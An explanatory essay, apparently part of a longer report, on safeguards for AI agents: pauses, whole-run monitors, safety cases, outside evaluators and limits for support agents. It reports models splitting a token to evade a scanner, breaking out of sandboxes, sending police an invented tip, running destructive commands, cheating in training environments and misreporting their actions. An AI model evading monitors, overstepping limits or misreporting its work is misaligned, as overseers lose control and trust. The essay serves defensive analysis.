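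Pausing is the simplest of the old measures and probably the most expensive. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after an incident in September, according to IT之家. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. For several weeks it also paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Anthropic delayed another stage of training by six weeks, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that this decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

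### Monitoring a sequence of actions

Many controls judge one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this was not enough for a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model tried to reach data it was not supposed to have, and a scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only when its code ran, so the scanner never received the whole token. It told the user in its comments that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

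OpenAI paused employees' access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run while it is in progress. If the steps together suggest that the model is bypassing a security boundary or a user's constraint, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user. The user can inspect the actions and resume the session if the alarm was false.

Advocates of a dedicated layer mean cases like this when they describe harm from a series of permitted actions. The rules in Schneider's theory depend only on what has already happened. OpenAI's monitor has a harder task because it must predict what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to, and that prediction can be wrong.

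OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, but OpenAI gives neither a catch rate nor a false alarm rate. The model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. One was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. A rating based on what the command would have done might have been higher.

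A monitor also protects only the runs it covers. On 20 July, OpenAI published these safeguards for employees' use of the model. The next day, it disclosed that several models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Reviewing old runs is a much bigger job than watching a single one. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 working years. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Security teams have long used log searches like the first stage, but a company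 could hardly do the second without a model.

A later review cannot prevent the harm, though. On 18 July, a Claude model generating example tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police an invented homicide tip. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal. The police system had flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so an ordinary endpoint control had contained the mistake ten weeks before Anthropic knew about it.

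Monitoring works best if the model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing, but a model rewarded in training for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its real plans. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded models on their reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, and has added safeguards against this. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants industry-wide limits on more capable models, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor them. OpenAI argues for common standards partly because its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

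### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries used the method before AI developers did. Britain, for example, began requiring safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

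For example, a shop might claim that its support agent cannot lose more than $5,000 a day through refunds. It would argue that every refund goes through the payment service, that the service caps refunds from the agent's account at $5,000 a day, and that the agent cannot change this cap. As evidence, it would provide tests in which a scripted model requests more than the cap, and a list of who can change the setting. A critic can then challenge each step. If the agent can also grant store credit, the first step is false, and the shop has to extend the cap to cover credit or withdraw the claim.

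OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises what OpenAI wants them to cover:

- Training: developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keep automated graders from reading the models' reasoning.
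- Containment: developers should use their own models to attack the sandboxes and the systems around them.
- Monitoring: a live monitor should detect misaligned actions, pause the run before it causes harm and alert someone on call.
- Investigation: developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them.

These measures are sensible, but they are not yet a safety case. Unalterable transcripts, for example, help investigators after an incident but are not evidence that one is unlikely. A safety case would have to link each measure to a claim, such as one about how many dangerous actions the monitor misses and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

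OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. One reason is that a training run is meant to change the model, so evidence from last week may no longer apply, whereas an aircraft's design stays the same between approvals. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks fully implementing it would put developers far ahead of where they are now.

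A safety case is a form of assurance but not a layer, because no action passes through it. It can rest entirely on old controls, as the shop's does, and the method is older than LLM agents. Advocates of extended practice can therefore claim it as fairly as advocates of dedicated layers can.

### Outside evaluators

A company may overlook weak points in its own safety case, so outside review of the evidence helps. ITPro reports that OpenAI has given four organisations access to internal models and systems. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will search for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

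These evaluators work under agreements with OpenAI, and the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, so they are less independent than a government inspector would be. But even preparing for outside scrutiny can help. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic noticed a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, and these contained the fourth incident.

### When an agent works around a limit

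Anthropic's four cyber incidents began with a configuration error that left its models connected to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that the incidents were not caused by a model deciding to break out. By contrast, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that circumvented the controls meant to isolate them.

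This difference affects how much protection a control provides. Suppose an environment has 100 controls, each with an independent 1% chance of being faulty. An agent that runs into one by accident gets through 1% of the time. An agent that tries all 100 gets through 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100), and repairing the fault it used last time barely changes this figure.

An agent that keeps trying can also learn from each refusal. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent try again, which is sensible for ordinary coding, but in a hacking test the next attempt may be worse. Anthropic's classifier for test environments therefore ends the task after blocking an escape attempt.

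Developers also have to test differently. Before an evaluation, Anthropic asks outside testers to let the model itself try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. OpenAI continuously uses teams of its strongest models in the same way. As Anderson warned, a failed attack doesn't prove that the system is secure. Security engineers have long had methods for dealing with malicious users, but the teams that deploy agents may lack them if they have thought of agents only as unreliable software.

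The distinction is sometimes unclear in practice. Anthropic attributes most of the cases it reported in October to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. But in one of them, according to Search Engine Journal, a model that was supposed to stop before submitting a form submitted it because it expected another confirmation page. People make this mistake too, and a practice copy of the form would have made it harmless.

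Some of Anthropic's remedies are meant to make agents less inclined to work around limits. The company advises testers to confirm that every task can be completed, because agents often try forbidden methods when no permitted one works. It also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in the spring and flagged over 10% of the environments for faults, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

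To test whether such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated cyber tests, the model would then attack outside systems to complete its task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. Anthropic does not claim that cheating is the only cause, but if it is an important one, better training would reduce a problem that both camps otherwise try to contain from outside the model.

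### What a firm with a support agent can use

Most companies cannot retrain the model they use, may not be able to read its full reasoning, and don't run thousands of hacking tests on models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's new rules for testers exempt customers who use models with normal safeguards, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that its research settings differ from the settings in which customers use its products. The 2024 proposal for safety cases also leaves out companies that build products on other firms' models.

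A support agent cannot work in complete isolation either, because it has to answer customers and look up orders, but its owner can block every connection it doesn't need. A small firm can also afford to keep keys out of the agent's reach, store logs where the agent cannot edit them, have a tested way to stop it, and give it a permitted way to fail, such as passing a complaint it cannot solve to a person. A monitor that judges whole runs is harder to justify for an agent that can only read orders and issue small refunds.

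The behaviour may carry over to other kinds of agent even if the remedies don't. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose model, after internal tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, it did so because the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and sometimes continued without asking for permission. Both faults would be serious in a support agent, and neither requires hacking skill.

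Released models have protections that the models in Anthropic's incidents lacked. Anthropic points to its cyber classifiers and to auto mode in Claude Code. It also tested two newer models in a simulation of one incident and found that they took harmful actions much less often, but still at "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not apply to real systems. However, a classifier that blocks malware is not designed to stop a refund to the wrong customer, so the firm still needs its own limit in the payment service.
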